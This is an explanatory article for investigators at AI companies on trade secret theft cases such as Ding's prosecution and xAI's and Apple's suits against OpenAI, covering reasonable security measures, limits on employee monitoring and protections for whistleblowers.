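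This is awkward for Google, because the indictment stated that only employees whose jobs related to the subject could open the stolen secrets. The defence also seems to have done better than the guilty verdicts suggest. The jury had to mark which documents were secrets that Ding had stolen, and the defence's later motion, quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), states that the jury found 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets unproven.

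That leaves 15, or 13%. They were apparently enough because the prosecutors had grouped the secrets into seven categories, one for each theft count, and a count can stand even if some of its documents are rejected. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody knows whether the other 97 were rejected because of broad access, the patents or something else. Even so, an investigator does better to pick a few documents that the company can show were valuable, restricted and unpublished than to claim that everything the thief took was secret.

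Broad access inside a company doesn't by itself destroy secrecy. Google's employees had all signed agreements to keep its information confidential, so a document that 160,000 of them could open might still be unknown to every competitor. Google also protected its information with guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor logins, training and software that logged file transfers.

Ding's own words suggested that he knew the documents were confidential. In August 2022 the chairman of Rongshu, the Chinese start-up that had hired him, asked him about Google's internal document library. Ding replied that its documents were subject to confidentiality requirements but that knowledge wasn't, once a person had left the job. That is a fair summary of the law, and by copying the documents he violated the requirements he described.

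His lawyers also said that he never used, transferred or sold anything. But copying a trade secret without permission can be a crime before anyone uses it, if the thief intends to benefit someone other than the owner and knows the owner will be harmed. In June 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)).

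The espionage convictions failed because Ding had uploaded the secrets by spring 2023, while the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. At a hearing reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Chhabria said he could hardly infer an intent in April from what Ding did in September or October. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the documents again in December, but the judge said they hadn't told the jury that this download was itself a theft. Chhabria found that by late 2023 Ding had developed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

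An investigator can avoid this gap by putting the copying and the evidence of motive on one timeline from the start. A job offer from a rival dated two weeks before the first upload is much more useful than one from six months after the last upload.

### What "reasonable measures" require

Courts expect companies to take reasonable precautions, not to have perfect security. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a federal appeals court explained that precautions have drawbacks as well as benefits, because a company that locks up every drawing can't build anything. Whether a further precaution is reasonable depends on the secret's value and on how much the precaution would hinder work.

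Owners lose when they neglect simple precautions. In *Yellowfin Yachts v. Barker Boatworks* (2018), a boat maker had encouraged a sales executive to keep customer information on a personal laptop and phone. The executive had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company hadn't marked the information as confidential or asked him to delete it when he left. The court held that the company had not made reasonable efforts to protect the information.

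An AI company probably needs at least signed agreements, labels that staff use consistently, access limited to people with a reason for it, and a check that leavers lose their access and return their devices. It should be able to prove each of these for the document in dispute. A training recipe that only 40 people could open is far easier to defend in court than one that anybody could find by searching. The company should also keep old versions of its access lists, since a trial may come years after the theft.

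### When thieves change employers: xAI v. OpenAI

Evidence that an employee took files doesn't prove that the new employer wanted them. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files before he was due to join OpenAI. xAI said that, when questioned, he had admitted taking files, and that it later found others he hadn't mentioned. Li didn't immediately comment. In early September a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

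Later that month xAI sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of hiring several xAI employees and encouraging them to steal. OpenAI called the suit harassment and said it had no interest in other labs' secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

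Even if all eight had taken something, xAI still needed facts suggesting that OpenAI had induced the theft, or had obtained or used the secrets while knowing or having reason to know where they came from. An employee may take files to feel prepared for a new job without telling anyone at the new company.

On June 15 Lin dismissed the revised complaint too, ruling that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). This time she didn't allow xAI another attempt (Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). Neither dismissal decided whether Li took anything, which is the subject of the separate suit.

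A recruiter's message asking for a particular file, or a copy of the file on the new employer's servers, would have linked the new employer to the theft. Rippling claims to have such a link to its competitor Deel, because the suspected informant searched for a decoy channel that Rippling had mentioned only in a letter to Deel's side. Without a link, the company can still sue the employee and send the new employer a letter identifying the missing files. If the new employer then uses the files, it will find it hard to claim that it had no reason to know they were stolen.

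### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on July 10, 2026, alleges more about the new employer's own conduct. The defendants include Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief, and Chang Liu, a former iPhone hardware engineer. Apple alleges that they used its secrets to help OpenAI develop devices and to get more secrets from Apple staff in job interviews. It also alleges that they told new hires how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). If Apple can prove that a senior OpenAI manager did this, it will have the link to the new employer's conduct that xAI lacked.

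OpenAI denies all the allegations. It says it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets, and that Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information.

Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop and downloaded confidential files after leaving. In *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), OpenAI responds that Apple employees had contacted him for help finding information. It published messages from the weeks after his last day, January 22, in which a former colleague copies work files from Liu's iCloud account and asks him about product decisions. In March the colleague added other Apple staff to the conversation, and one called it "highly irregular" and asked to leave. OpenAI also says that former Apple employees often keep access to files because Apple doesn't remove it properly.

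The messages support an innocent explanation for some of Liu's contact with Apple material. They also show work files in his iCloud account after he left, which slightly supports Apple's case. It is unclear whether the messages explain the downloads, because the messages don't establish details such as which files he opened and whether anybody had asked about those files. An investigator at Apple could compare each download with the request nearest to it in time.

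OpenAI also published emails about a mistake by Apple's outside lawyer. In February he meant to thank another former Apple employee for a phone call, but sent the email to OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang. Chang had received no such call and accused him of lying. The lawyer apologised the next day. OpenAI says Apple did not raise the matter again until it sued nearly five months later. The error let OpenAI portray Apple as careless, and the delay makes the matter look less urgent, but the error doesn't affect whether anyone stole anything.

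On October 13 Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken" (Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*). At a hearing the next day he said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, but called Apple's request to inspect every device that held its secrets a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that Apple would inspect only a few people's devices (Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026).

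OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed Apple trade secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). Such copies preserve evidence without immediately revealing everything to the other side. By October 28, the court had ordered OpenAI to give more details about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026).

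Hours before the October 14 hearing, OpenAI accused a former employee, who had moved from Apple to OpenAI and back to Apple, of sending more than 100 highly confidential files about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts. It said this person had also presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence for the claims and that OpenAI was trying to distract from the case against it.

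The reasoning in the xAI case also applies here. The 100 files, if they exist, would be evidence against the employee but wouldn't show that Apple wanted them. The alleged presentation is more serious for Apple, because executives who saw a rival's unreleased plans would have had reason to ask where they came from.

### Limits on monitoring staff

European data-protection law lets employers monitor staff for security if the monitoring is necessary for a stated purpose and no more intrusive than that purpose justifies. Consent seldom makes monitoring lawful, because an employee can't freely refuse an employer. Large-scale monitoring normally requires a written assessment of the risks to staff. The law also restricts decisions made by software alone, so a person should review an alarm before the company suspends anybody over it.

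In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's judges had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they hadn't checked whether he knew how closely the company was watching or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the court accepted hidden cameras at a supermarket's tills. The manager had good reason to suspect serious theft, and the filming lasted only ten days.

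An AI company can justify recording who opens a training recipe more easily than recording everything on every screen. In December 2024, France's data regulator fined a property company €40,000 for monitoring that included regular screenshots and counts of employees' idle time. An AI company should start with access records, which reveal little about employees' private lives, and read messages only when it has a specific suspicion. It should especially avoid software marketed as detecting anger from employees' faces or voices, because the EU's AI Act bans most workplace systems that infer emotions from biometric data.

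US employers have more freedom to monitor their own systems, though New York requires them to tell new staff in writing that they may be monitored. Federal labour law protects most employees below management when they discuss pay and conditions or organise together, and employers may not spy on those activities. Searching a suspect's chat messages for design documents therefore carries fairly little legal risk, but an investigator who searches the whole company's messages for "union" risks breaking that law.

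### Keeping safety reports out of the inquiry

An employee gathering evidence of a danger may look very much like a thief, because both open documents outside their own work, save copies and say little about it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives a person immunity under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A company has to mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements, or it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee it failed to tell.

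The immunity doesn't cover breaking into a system to get the documents, or giving them to a journalist. It also requires a suspected violation of law, and a dangerous AI model can be legal. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer claimed immunity, but the judge refused to dismiss the case before hearing evidence about his purpose. A whistleblower with a good defence may therefore still face a long and expensive lawsuit.

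Other laws fill some of the gaps. Since January 2026, California has protected certain safety staff at companies that build the most advanced models when they report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no other law. The largest companies must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company. The European trade secrets directive protects people who reveal misconduct to serve the general public interest, even if they reveal it to someone other than an official.

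An employer's motive for dismissing someone can be hard to judge. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless safety document with outside researchers for feedback. He said a major reason for his dismissal was an earlier memo he had sent the board, warning of weak protection against foreign spies. OpenAI said his security concerns didn't lead to his departure. A dated note of what started the inquiry, written before the investigators knew about the memo, would help show which side is right.

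Companies can reduce the danger by requiring such a note in every case. It should name the document at risk and the conduct that raised suspicion, and criticism of the company should never count as suspicious. If investigators come across messages to a regulator, a lawyer or the internal reporting channel, they should stop reading and pass them to a lawyer outside the inquiry, who can decide whether the copying was part of a protected report. The company should also not plant decoys or individually marked copies among its safety reports and complaint procedures, where they would mainly catch people raising concerns.

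A thief can also pretend to be a whistleblower, so a report to a regulator shouldn't automatically end the inquiry. The copied documents usually help to tell the two apart. Someone worried about a dangerous model has an obvious reason to copy its test results, but not the customer list. But frightened people often copy too much, and the company can ask for unrelated files back without punishing the person for reporting.

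The board can check for bias by comparing how often investigators look into people who have raised safety concerns with how often they look into everyone else. If 100 of 5,000 employees (2%) have raised concerns, about one inquiry in a total of 40 should involve one of them. If six do, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is only about 1 in 7,000. There may be an innocent reason, since safety researchers read widely and set off more alarms. Someone outside the security team should then review all six cases and compare them with those of other employees who set off the same alarms but weren't investigated.
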